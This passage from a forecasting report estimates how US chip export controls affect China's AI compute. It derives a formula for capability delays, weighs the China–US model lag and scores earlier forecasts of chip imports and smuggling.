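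China's loss is smaller than the 420,000 H100e difference between the two outcomes because its companies can replace some of that compute. If they replace a third of it by renting inside the United States, using sites below the threshold or buying smuggled chips, they lose 280,000 H100e. Any smuggled replacements belong in the smuggling estimate, so including them here would count them twice.

Forecasters have to weight the two outcomes by judgement, and the early evidence is mixed. Malaysia's government told data-centre operators to stop serving the blacklisted companies, and BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. But The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that officials lack the customer records they need and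 asked Washington for the names of importers. Carnegie's Tan warned in May that cloud controls could provoke Chinese retaliation, as the Affiliates Rule did, so a suspension is plausible.

If Washington enforces the rule until mid-2027 and then suspends it, Chinese companies would get 40,000 new H100e in the first half of the year and 200,000 in the second. After subtracting lapsed rentals, they would end the year with 640,000. With illustrative weights of 40% on full enforcement, 25% on a mid-year suspension and 35% on no enforcement, their average year-end total is about 667,000 H100e. Malaysian users end the year with 145,000 to 150,000 under either outcome in the table, so the forecast for Malaysian developers hardly depends on the weights.

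## Converting compute forecasts into AI timelines

A forecaster can use estimates of imports, domestic chips, smuggling and rentals to work out how much compute a country's developers would have in each policy state. Forecasting AI timelines also requires estimating how much later those developers would reach a given capability with less compute. A one-line formula gives a first estimate of this delay. The estimated delay from halving compute ranges from three to nine months, depending mostly on whether researchers need compute to improve their algorithms.

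### From delivered chips to released models

The owner of newly installed chips divides them among serving users, running experiments and training. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) shows that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more for experiments than for final training runs. New chips therefore mostly allow more tests of new methods, which take months to produce a better training recipe. In Epoch AI's example, the training run itself takes another three months.

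Some companies release a finished model almost at once, while others wait. The Chinese company Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its online service on 23 October 2026 and promised the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, by 4 November, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published charts that include internal models from August, September and November 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reported that none of the three was public by 5 December.

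| Link | Delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | 1–3 months | Assumed |
| Experiments that use the new chips | 2–6 months | Assumed |
| Training run | About 3 months | Epoch AI's example |
| Release | 0–4 months | Moonshot and Anthropic in 2026 |
| Total | 6–16 months | |

The links can overlap, so the total is probably too long for a company that already has a good recipe and is only waiting for chips.

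These delays apply with or without an export ban, so they cancel out when a forecaster compares two policies, but they determine when the difference becomes visible. On these figures, the H200s that reached China between August and October 2026 would affect released models between February 2027 and February 2028. Washington could ban a chip and reverse the ban before any model showed the effect, so seeing no change in the next few model releases wouldn't show that the ban did nothing.

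### The delay formula

Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer who finds a way to get the same result with half the operations has doubled its effective compute. Suppose that a country's effective compute is C₀ today and grows by a factor G each year, and that its developers reach some capability after t years, when effective compute hits a threshold C*:

C₀ × G^t = C*

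Now suppose that policy leaves the country with a fraction f of the compute it would have had. Its developers reach the same threshold d years later:

f × C₀ × G^(t + d) = C*

Dividing the second equation by the first gives f × G^d = 1, so the delay is

d = ln(1/f) ÷ ln G

The delay doesn't depend on the starting level or the threshold. A forecaster can therefore estimate it without knowing how much compute the capability requires, which nobody knows for capabilities that don't exist yet.

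If export rules halve a country's compute, and compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI finds for worldwide sales, the delay is ln 2 ÷ ln 2.5 years, or about nine months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. With both kinds of growth, effective compute rises 2.5 × 6 = 15-fold a year, and the delay falls to about three months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold for algorithmic progress, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates 3.5-fold.

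| Yearly algorithmic gain | G | Delay if compute halves | Delay if compute falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 9.1 months | 30 months |
| 2-fold | 5 | 5.2 months | 17 months |
| 3.5-fold | 8.75 | 3.8 months | 13 months |
| 6-fold | 15 | 3.1 months | 10 months |

G has to be the growth rate for the country in question. If a country's compute grows only 1.5-fold a year and there are no algorithmic gains, halving its compute causes a delay of 20 months, more than twice the delay at the world's growth rate.

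The fraction f should describe the compute used for research and training, which may fall by less than the total. Suppose that a country's companies use half their compute to serve users and half for research, and that policy halves the total. If they keep research compute at 80% of its previous level, f is 0.8 and the delay is about three months instead of nine, even with no algorithmic gains. They would then serve far fewer users and lose revenue. They may also lose capability, since Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could pull ahead by training directly on user feedback.

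Losing Nvidia imports can cut China's training compute by a larger fraction than its total compute. Blablová and Rahman found that Chinese developers often run finished models on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for large training runs. Over 90% of the 130 Chinese language models they examined from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware.

### Whether better algorithms need compute

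The three-month figure assumes that the country's algorithms improve just as fast after it loses half its compute. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, so progress would slow except where they could learn better methods from foreign papers.

Whitfill and colleagues model this with a standard equation from the economics of innovation, in which the pace of algorithmic progress depends on the compute spent on experiments and on how much harder new ideas become to find. In the long run, the level of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to experimental compute raised to a power, here called s. They cite an estimate for OpenAI of about 0.95. Halving compute would then eventually leave algorithms at 0.5^0.95, or 52%, of the efficiency they would have had. Both losses count, so the formula becomes

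d = (1 + s) × ln(1/f) ÷ ln G

| How far algorithms depend on the country's own compute | Delay if compute halves |
|---|---|
| Not at all (s = 0) | 3.1 months |
| Researchers provide two thirds of the input (s = 0.31) | 4.0 months |
| Strongly (s = 0.95), with G still 15 | 6.0 months |
| Growth in compute is the only source of progress | 9.1 months |

The delay in the last row is the same as the delay with no algorithmic gains. If algorithms improve only because compute grows, G is 2.5^(1 + s), and the factor 1 + s cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. A forecaster who believes that compute drives all algorithmic progress should therefore use nine months, however fast algorithms are improving.

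Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 are the best recent evidence on how much AI progress comes from algorithms. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A commenter on the forum thread backslashN's Shortform (2026) points out that "most" doesn't rule out the largest Claude models having used more.

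Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives an example from the same data. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, predicted text almost equally well after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference comes from the later stage, in which a model learns by trial and error.

A run of 10²⁶ operations is small next to a national stock. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice (an assumed figure):

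10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 989 trillion) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 32,000 H100s for 90 days

That is under 2% of ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute inside China, so export rules are unlikely to stop China's largest companies from training a model of that size. The experiments needed to develop the training recipe are a bigger obstacle. If final training runs take a tenth of research compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in one of their checks, the same developer needs about 320,000 H100s for research. That is almost a fifth of the estimated compute in China, which dozens of developers share.

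Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. So the statement that algorithms dominate rules out the first row of the 9.1-month reading, in which only chips improve, but leaves open how much compute the algorithms required. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, might have helped to answer that. METR had unusual access to Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

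The dependence on compute may grow as AI models do more of the research. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, expects this automation to speed up progress even if training runs don't get much larger, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But the models doing the research also run on chips. A country with half the compute can run half as many of them, so s could rise towards or above OpenAI's 0.95.

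A country with few chips may also gain less than a country with many from the same algorithms, because some algorithms save more compute in larger training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a technique saves only a tenth of the compute in a tiny training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Davidson was examining whether AI could improve itself rapidly without more chips, and concluded that scale dependence probably has only a small effect on that question.

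If a country that develops many of its own methods permanently lost half its research compute, four to six months would be a reasonable central range for the delay. For a country that mostly copies methods, three months is a reasonable estimate.

### A six-month halt and a permanent cut

The formula treats f as fixed, but a sales ban changes f gradually because it cuts the flow of new chips, not the existing stock. The table covers two cases for a country whose stock grows 2.5-fold a year. In the first, all deliveries stop for six months and then return to the level they would have reached anyway, and buyers never make up the missed chips. In the second, a rule permanently halves deliveries. The table gives the delay in months for a capability that the country reaches at each date, assuming no algorithmic gains.

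| Time since the rule began | Six-month halt | Deliveries halved for good |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| 1 year | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| 2 years | 1.3 | 7.1 |
| 3 years | 0.5 | 8.3 |
| Long run | 0 | 9.1 |

The halt sets the country back more at first, but the missing chips soon become a small part of a much larger stock, and after three years the country is only two weeks behind. The effect of the permanent cut builds slowly and is still growing after three years. Sixfold algorithmic gains that don't depend on compute reduce every figure to about a third.

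The six-month delay persists if the halt also stops the supply chain from growing, for example because a chip factory can't expand without imported machines. Deliveries then resume where they left off, and everything afterwards arrives six months late. A forecaster should therefore ask whether deliveries will return to the old schedule after a reversal or stay behind it.

Short reversals matter less for timelines than for quarterly sales. The H20 ban formally lasted about three months, and it would hardly have affected any capability forecast for 2028 if Nvidia's deliveries had fully resumed. But Beijing's resistance made the ban closer to a permanent cut.

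### When compute grows more slowly

Some rules, most obviously controls on chipmaking machines, could reduce the growth rate of compute year after year, which is worse than losing a fixed fraction of compute. If yearly growth in effective compute falls from 2.5-fold to 1.58-fold, its logarithmic growth rate halves, so the remaining time to reach any given level of compute doubles. A capability two years away would then take four years, and one four years away would take eight.

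Whitfill and colleagues studied this kind of slowdown using METR's time horizon. METR measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a human, and an AI model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew at a roughly steady rate. From these two trends and the model of algorithmic progress, Whitfill and colleagues derive that the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute.

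They tested one part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. The theory predicts a straight line when the log of the time horizon is plotted against the log of training compute. A single slope across 30 data points explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its compute. They don't call the result decisive, because most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks and the line flattened somewhat at the top.

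One forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows around 2028. If the past trend continued, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2029. With the slowdown, it would do so in 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the time before they are reached falls in the period of slow growth.

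The results change little if human researchers also contribute to algorithmic progress. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, or by about 40% under the same formula if compute grows 2.5-fold a year. The results change much more if each doubling of compute yields a smaller gain than the last, as the flattening line may indicate. In that case, a one-week time horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

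These dates need updating. Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, sped up by 90% in April 2024, and the growth of METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Because these models use a different method, the ratio between compute growth and capability growth, which the forecast holds constant, has probably shifted. The measure is also uncertain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI R&D-relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refits METR's data with different statistical models.

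The study also assumes that compute rather than research labour limits algorithmic progress. If AI researchers can improve AI without many more chips, compute slowdowns will cause much shorter delays than the study forecasts. Its method, and its finding that later milestones slip further, are more useful than its dates.

### How far China trails

A capability lag is the number of months since the world's best models first reached the current level of a country's best models. Published figures for China and for open-weight models, which anyone can download, vary with the test and the period. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap.

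| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | American and Chinese models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Closed and open-weight models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Closed models and Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Closed and open models, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Closed and open models, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

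*How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, eight of them with questions that developers can't see. Open models' lag on those eight is about twice as long, which suggests that some open models do well on public tests partly because their developers prepared for those tests.

The gap also differs by skill. In July 2026 the British and American government AI institutes tested Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, on cyberattacks. It scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark on turning known software flaws into working attacks. Three months earlier, Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford's finding that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart. Converting score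 gaps like these into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising.

A lag measured in months also depends on how fast the leaders improve. In late 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max trailed Google's Gemini 3 Pro by nearly nine points on Epoch AI's index, and an American model had passed Qwen3-Max's level seven months before Gemini 3 Pro appeared. In 2026, the average gap between open and closed models was eight points, but that was a lag of only four months. The lag in months can therefore shrink because the leaders are improving faster, even if the followers haven't narrowed the gap in points.

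Even the date used changes the estimated lag. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights and 93 days behind a month later. Counting from its online launch instead gives 52 days.

### Why the lag is smaller than the compute gap suggests

Epoch AI's customs-based estimates give the United States about seven times as much compute as China. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The delay formula converts such gaps into predicted lags:

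| Compute gap | Predicted lag, compute only (G = 2.5) | Predicted lag, equal algorithms (G = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 21 months | 7 months |
| 7-fold | 25 months | 9 months |
| 10-fold | 30 months | 10 months |

The observed lag of three to seven months is far below the values in the compute-only column, and at or below the lowest value in the second column. The second column already makes the strong assumption that Chinese developers' algorithms are as good as the Americans' at any given time. If they had to discover everything with their own chips, they would be about two years behind. At G = 15, a seven-month lag corresponds to a fivefold gap in effective compute, and a three-month lag to a twofold gap. Something other than equally good algorithms must make up the rest of the compute gap.

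Greater efficiency is one possible explanation for the gap, since a shortage of chips pushes developers to economise. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI may have used for o1, though the o1 figure is a guess. However, Epoch AI doubts that efficiency explains much of the gap. Companies with more compute can run more experiments and pay researchers more, and they produced most of the major innovations, including reasoning models.

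Copying ideas helps. Several developers had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing the first one. But a follower still has to work out which details matter and train a model for perhaps three months while the leaders move on. Ideas also flow in both directions, since American companies read the papers that Chinese developers publish.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, favours followers more clearly. Epoch AI's evidence, which it calls patchy, suggests that distillation reduces the compute required several-fold. DeepSeek-R1's abilities can be transferred to a smaller model with about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) of output, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Distillation works less well as the model being trained gets smaller, and gains on a few benchmarks may not carry over to other tasks.

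American companies strengthened their defences against distillation in 2026, which offers a rough test of whether Chinese labs depend on it. DoNews' *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, an opinion column, describes a lull of more than two months in notable Chinese releases, which many readers took as proof of dependence on copying. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored close to the best American models. This one release weakens the strongest version of the claim but can't settle it, because Moonshot could have collected useful outputs before the defences improved.

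Counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad reduces the national compute gap from about sevenfold to about fivefold, and the predicted lag from nine months to seven.

The measured lag between American and Chinese models is too short because the figures compare only public models. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Anthropic's unreleased November model scored well above its best public one. If American companies hold back models for four months on average (an illustrative figure) and Chinese companies release theirs immediately, a public lag of three months means an actual lag of seven.

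If the compute gap is fivefold after counting rentals and the real lag is about seven months, equal algorithms would explain the data, and followers would need only to keep up with foreign methods, by whatever route. If the gap between companies is tenfold and the real lag is three months, distillation or superior efficiency would have to supply another factor of five. It is unclear from the evidence which case is correct. In either case, the small lag doesn't show that compute is unimportant.

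For a country behind the leaders, forecasting the leaders' timeline first, then adding a lag and adjusting it for policy, is safer. If China is now three to seven months behind, a further permanent halving of its research compute would add about three months if it keeps copying algorithms freely, making the lag six to ten months. Anything that slows the leaders also delays the follower, and a successful defence against distillation could lengthen the lag even if the follower's chip supply did not change.

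### How timeline beliefs shape export rules

Officials' beliefs about AI timelines also affect export policy. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent* (2026) traces this influence back to the first controls. It cites Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry and attributes the 2022 rules to the National Security Council's view that advanced chips would drive AI progress. Many experts then believed that models would keep improving as developers added data and compute. Brookings argues that expectations of superintelligence, AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks, motivated the 2023 update and the AI Diffusion Rule.

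In a January 2026 article, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman explicitly linked export controls to the pace of AI progress. They asked whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence or plateau. If it accelerates, they argued, rivals couldn't quickly copy the result, so the United States should tighten controls along the whole chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability".

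Brookings accepted the question but reached the opposite conclusion. It judged that AI had plateaued, so strict controls would deprive American companies of their largest foreign market for little benefit, and the approval of H200 sales was probably right. The plateau premise no longer holds. Most of Epoch AI's measures showed acceleration within two months, and Anthropic's November model is a large step beyond anything on sale. Brookings's remaining argument, that Chinese developers do well despite the controls, doesn't depend on a plateau, but a small lag has several explanations.

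Beliefs about superintelligence don't decide export policy on their own. The US government let H20 sales resume as part of a deal over rare earths, and Nvidia lobbied hard for the H200. But the Commerce Department put "American Super Intelligence Technology" in the title of its November 2026 announcement on remote access, so the idea is part of official reasoning.

Evidence that a frontier model can be trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations could lead officials to conclude either that chip controls can't work or that they have to cover much smaller quantities of chips. In the related area of rules for large AI developers, Anthropic has since June 2026 recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the earlier figure, IT之家 reported. The remote-access rule's threshold of about 760 H100s is already low by comparison. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would need over ten years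 for 10²⁶ operations and about one year for 10²⁵. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ about fifteen months from now.

Because of this feedback, a forecaster can't estimate the probabilities of policy and progress separately and then multiply them. Suppose that fast progress (G = 15) and slow progress (G = 2.5) are equally likely, and that the US government blocks sales with a probability of 70% if progress is fast and 30% if it is slow. Suppose also that blocking sales would halve a country's compute, which would delay it by three months in the fast case and nine in the slow one.

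| | Chance of fast progress and closed sales | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Policy depends on progress | 35% | 2.4 months |
| Forecaster assumes independence, with a 50% chance of closure | 25% | 3.0 months |

Assuming that sales closures are independent of the speed of AI progress overstates the average delay by a quarter, because closures are most likely in the case where they cause the least delay. It also understates the chance that sales close while capabilities are advancing quickly. A simulation can avoid both errors by drawing the speed of progress first and then setting the closing and reopening rates for that speed.

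## Comparing past forecasts with outcomes

A forecaster can check a simulation like this only against what later happens. A forecast that depends on policy can be wrong because the forecaster misjudged what governments and sellers would allow, or because they misjudged how many chips would arrive given those decisions. If someone predicts 600,000 H100e and almost none arrive because sales stopped, their estimate of how many would arrive with sales open may still have been good.

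### Scoring the rule and the chips separately

The logarithmic score measures both errors on the same scale. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster assigned to what happened. It is zero for a forecaster who was certain and right, 0.69 for one who gave the actual outcome a 50% chance, and 2.30 for one who gave it a 10% chance.

The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. Suppose someone believes the chance of a ban is 30%. Reporting 30% gives an expected penalty of 0.61, while reporting 10% to sound confident raises it to 0.76.

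The probability of a policy state and a quantity of chips together is the probability of the state times the probability of the quantity in that state. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

total penalty = −ln P(state) − ln P(quantity, given the state)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that sales to a country close and it imports 100,000 H100e that year. Two forecasters had each estimated the probability that sales would close and, if they did, the probability that imports would be between 50,000 and 150,000 H100e.

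| | Chance of closure | Chance of that quantity if closed | Rule penalty | Chip penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 30% | 20% | 1.20 | 1.61 | 2.81 |
| Forecaster B | 80% | 5% | 0.22 | 3.00 | 3.22 |

B forecast policy much better than A but has the worse total score, because B was too sure that almost no chips would arrive during a closure. B needs a wider range for imports during a closure and A needs a better model of policy, which neither could have learned from the total alone.

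The split works only if the forecaster defines the policy states beforehand. The same is true of prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. A question on whether Washington would permit H200 sales to China by the end of January 2026 would have resolved "yes", but one on whether 100,000 H200s would reach Chinese buyers by the end of June would have resolved "no", so the price of the first contract would have been a poor guide to deliveries.

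The logarithmic score has two drawbacks for quantities. It gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero probability to what happened, and it depends on how the forecaster divides the quantities into ranges. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids both. If F(x) is the forecast probability that at most x chips arrive, and y chips actually arrive, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

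The term 1[x ≥ y] equals 1 when x is at least y, and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is also a proper scoring rule, and it is measured in chips. For a single-number forecast, it equals the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome.

### A forecast of China's compute in 2026

In early 2026, Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS paper on smuggling, published a forecast of China's compute for that year on The Substrate. For legal H200 imports, he gave a 70% chance that China would import up to the American cap, which he put at about 890,000 chips. He put 20% weight on a uniform distribution between zero and 2.3 million, and gave a 10% chance that China would import almost none.

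Nvidia's reported sales imply roughly 100,000 chips so far. The probability that Grunewald's forecast gave to an outcome that low is

10% + 20% × (100,000 ÷ 2,300,000) ≈ 11%

The year isn't over, and 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, so the table scores the forecast against the current count and again assuming Beijing admits all of them by 31 December. It also includes two simple baseline forecasts, one that legal imports will equal the cap and one that they will stay near zero, as they were in late 2025.

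| Forecast | CRPS if 100,000 chips arrive | CRPS if 700,000 arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald's three scenarios | 589,000 | 150,000 |
| The cap, 890,000 | 790,000 | 190,000 |
| Almost none | 100,000 | 700,000 |

Lower scores are better. Grunewald did better than the cap in both cases because 30% of the probability was on other outcomes. The forecast of no change wins by a wide margin on the present count, but it would lose just as clearly if Beijing released the chips. A forecast of no change made in early 2025 would have missed the H20 ban.

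The error was about whether Beijing would allow large-scale imports, and AsiaOne reported that it was still withholding consent in November. The 70% scenario required Beijing to let in as many chips as Washington allowed out. That is now almost impossible, since even 700,000 chips would fall short of the cap and Nvidia has no plans to ship more.

The result also depends on what counts as an import. Grunewald forecast the compute that China would acquire, and excluded rented chips because the renter doesn't own them. Nvidia probably still owns most of the chips in Hong Kong, so they shouldn't count yet either. Someone who counted Hong Kong as part of China, as American export rules do, could already count 700,000 chips and call the forecast fairly good.

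The forecast for all channels combined looks much better. Grunewald expected China to acquire about 320,000 B300e in 2026, or 1.2 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 570,000 to 2.3 million H100e. He expected H200s to make up about 60% of the total and Huawei's Ascends about 25%.

| Channel in 2026 | Grunewald's forecast (H100e) | Later estimate (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal H200s | 730,000 | 100,000 |
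| Huawei's Ascends | 300,000 | 880,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends made abroad through proxies | 180,000 | 480,000, if smuggling matches 2025 |
| Total | 1.2 million | About 1.5 million |

The later figures for Huawei and smuggling come from Epoch AI. The total is well inside Grunewald's interval, mainly because he overestimated H200 imports and underestimated Huawei's output by about 600,000 H100e each. These errors cancelled out by luck, since memory limits Huawei's output through about 2027 and its factories could hardly have made more chips in response to the missing H200s. If Beijing had allowed the H200s in and Huawei had still made 880,000 H100e, China would have acquired almost twice the central forecast.

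### Forecasts whose conditions were never met

IFP's main ratios of new American to new Chinese compute in 2026 assumed either a ban with no smuggling or approval of the B30A. Neither happened, so neither ratio can be checked against the outcome.

Some of the numbers behind the ratios didn't depend on the policy, and a forecaster can still score those. IFP assumed that Chinese companies would make about 0.63 million H100e in 2026, while Epoch AI's figures now imply about 1.1 million. With the higher number, the American advantage under a perfect ban would have been

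19.6 million ÷ 1.1 million ≈ 18

instead of 31. The ratio is very sensitive to Chinese production because nothing else is in the denominator. Under the smallest export scenario, China also buys 4.3 million H100e, so the same correction only lowers the ratio from 4.0 to 3.6.

### Nvidia's guidance on China

Nvidia tells investors each quarter how much revenue to expect in the next. In August 2026 it forecast $108.0 billion, plus or minus 2%, for the quarter ending 25 October, assuming no data-centre compute revenue from China. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China that quarter.

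Evidence of some sales was already public in August. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, and several other companies expected similar deliveries soon, according to 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), a Chinese news report. At $27,000 a chip, the first two deliveries are worth about $540 million. Nvidia's new quarter had started on 27 July, so it had probably received some of that revenue by the time it published its guidance.

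A year earlier, Nvidia had also left China out of its guidance, and that time it was nearly right. Fortune reported that the company estimated possible H20 sales at $2 billion to $5 billion, but actual sales that quarter were about $50 million. China sales therefore differed by a factor of almost 50 between two quarters for which Nvidia's guidance had excluded China.

A zero of this kind can be consistent with a substantial chance of sales. A company that sees a 60% chance of no sales and a 40% chance of $2.4 billion could honestly give zero as its median forecast, although the average is almost $1 billion. Nvidia also has reasons to be cautious, since investors punish a company more for missing its own forecast than for beating it. In the October quarter, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, which was $7.8 billion above the midpoint of its guidance. Sales to China accounted for less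 than a third of that difference, and Nvidia would have beaten the top of its range without them. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates, shares rise* (2026), the company had also beaten Wall Street's sales estimates for 15 quarters in a row.

Nvidia has again left China out of its guidance for the quarter to January 2027. This omission deserves more weight than the one in its August guidance because the company has now also stopped shipping the licensed chips, as AsiaOne reported.

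### Early expectations of smuggling

In October 2023, a year after the first broad controls, two papers examined how chip smuggling might develop. Tim Fist and Grunewald wrote one for CNAS, and Grunewald and Michael Aird wrote the other for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Both described smuggling as limited at the time and warned that it could grow a great deal.

Smuggling grew, and Epoch AI's median estimate of the total through 2025 is 660,000 H100 equivalents. If that is about right, a 2023 forecast that treated smuggling as negligible would have been off by hundreds of thousands of H100 equivalents.

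But a warning that something could grow is hard to score. It would have fit either 20,000 or 500,000 smuggled chips a year, and it would not have been clearly wrong if smuggling had stayed small. The two papers also share an author, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Grunewald and Fist's 2025 paper is easier to score because it gave probabilities for how chips were smuggled in 2024. It put 75% on small resellers being the only major channel and 20% on cloud companies being a second one. If investigators establish that the cloud company Megaspeed was diverting large numbers of chips that year, the paper's logarithmic penalty is −ln 0.20, or 1.61. If small resellers were the only major channel, the penalty is −ln 0.75, or 0.29. Although the forecast is about 2024, it can't be scored until the investigation ends.

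### China's share of compute in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, contains several checkable claims about China. In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, which it gets by smuggling chips, buying older ones and making its own. Its leading developer is about six months behind the best American company.

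Both forecasts were close to the outcomes. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that China has about 10% of the world's compute. Including rented chips raises that share to 13–15%. Chinese models lagged by three to seven months on public tests, depending on the measure.

China's compute isn't known precisely enough to tell whether a forecast of 12% was better than one of 9% or 15%. ChinaTalk published two independent estimates, one that added up supply and one that worked back from the needs of training and serving Chinese models. Both came to about 2.8 million H100e, but the researchers are confident only that this figure is correct within an order of magnitude.

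The scenario was much less accurate about how China would organise its chips. It has Beijing pooling research in mid-2026, with one collective using about half of China's AI compute and over 80% of new chips going to a single zone next to a nuclear power station. In reality, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others were still ordering their own chips. Pooling affects timelines because a country that pools its chips can run larger experiments than one that divides the same number among dozens of developers.

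Kokotajlo and colleagues' forecast of 12% for China's share of compute was probably easier to make than a forecast for any single channel, because they didn't have to guess which chip Washington would license or whether Beijing would allow it in. They published it in the same month that the H20 ban began, and none of the later changes moved China's share very far.

### Predictions of a widening capability gap

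In January 2026, Tang Jie, a founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, warned that the gap between American and Chinese models might be widening, Bloomberg reported. Tang thought strong open-weight releases had made Chinese developers look closer to the leaders than they were. Interconnects took a similar view, that companies with closed models could pull ahead.

Public test results don't show a wider gap. On Epoch AI's index, the lag in months was shorter in 2026 than before, and the gap in points hardly changed. The figures for the two periods cover slightly different groups of models, so the shortening is less certain than it appears.

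Tang could still be right. The lag is longer on tests whose questions developers can't see, but without a matching figure for 2025, we can't tell whether it has grown. A growing gap between American companies' internal and public models could also hide a widening gap between the countries. To settle the question in 2027, forecasters should choose the tests now and say whether unreleased models count.

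At the same event, Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would leapfrog OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. His forecast is easier to score than a warning about a widening gap because it has a probability and a deadline, which is January 2029 at the earliest.

### Errors that recur

The clearest recurring error is overestimating how many American chips Beijing would admit. Grunewald made it, as did IFP when it expected Beijing's restrictions to be short-lived or to shrink, and anyone who treated Nvidia's figure of $2 billion to $5 billion for H20s as a likely outcome. In each case Washington had approved the sales or was considering doing so, and the forecaster paid less attention to Beijing. American analysts may naturally follow the government whose rules they can read. Beijing rarely publishes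 its import decisions, so forecasters also had much less evidence to work from.

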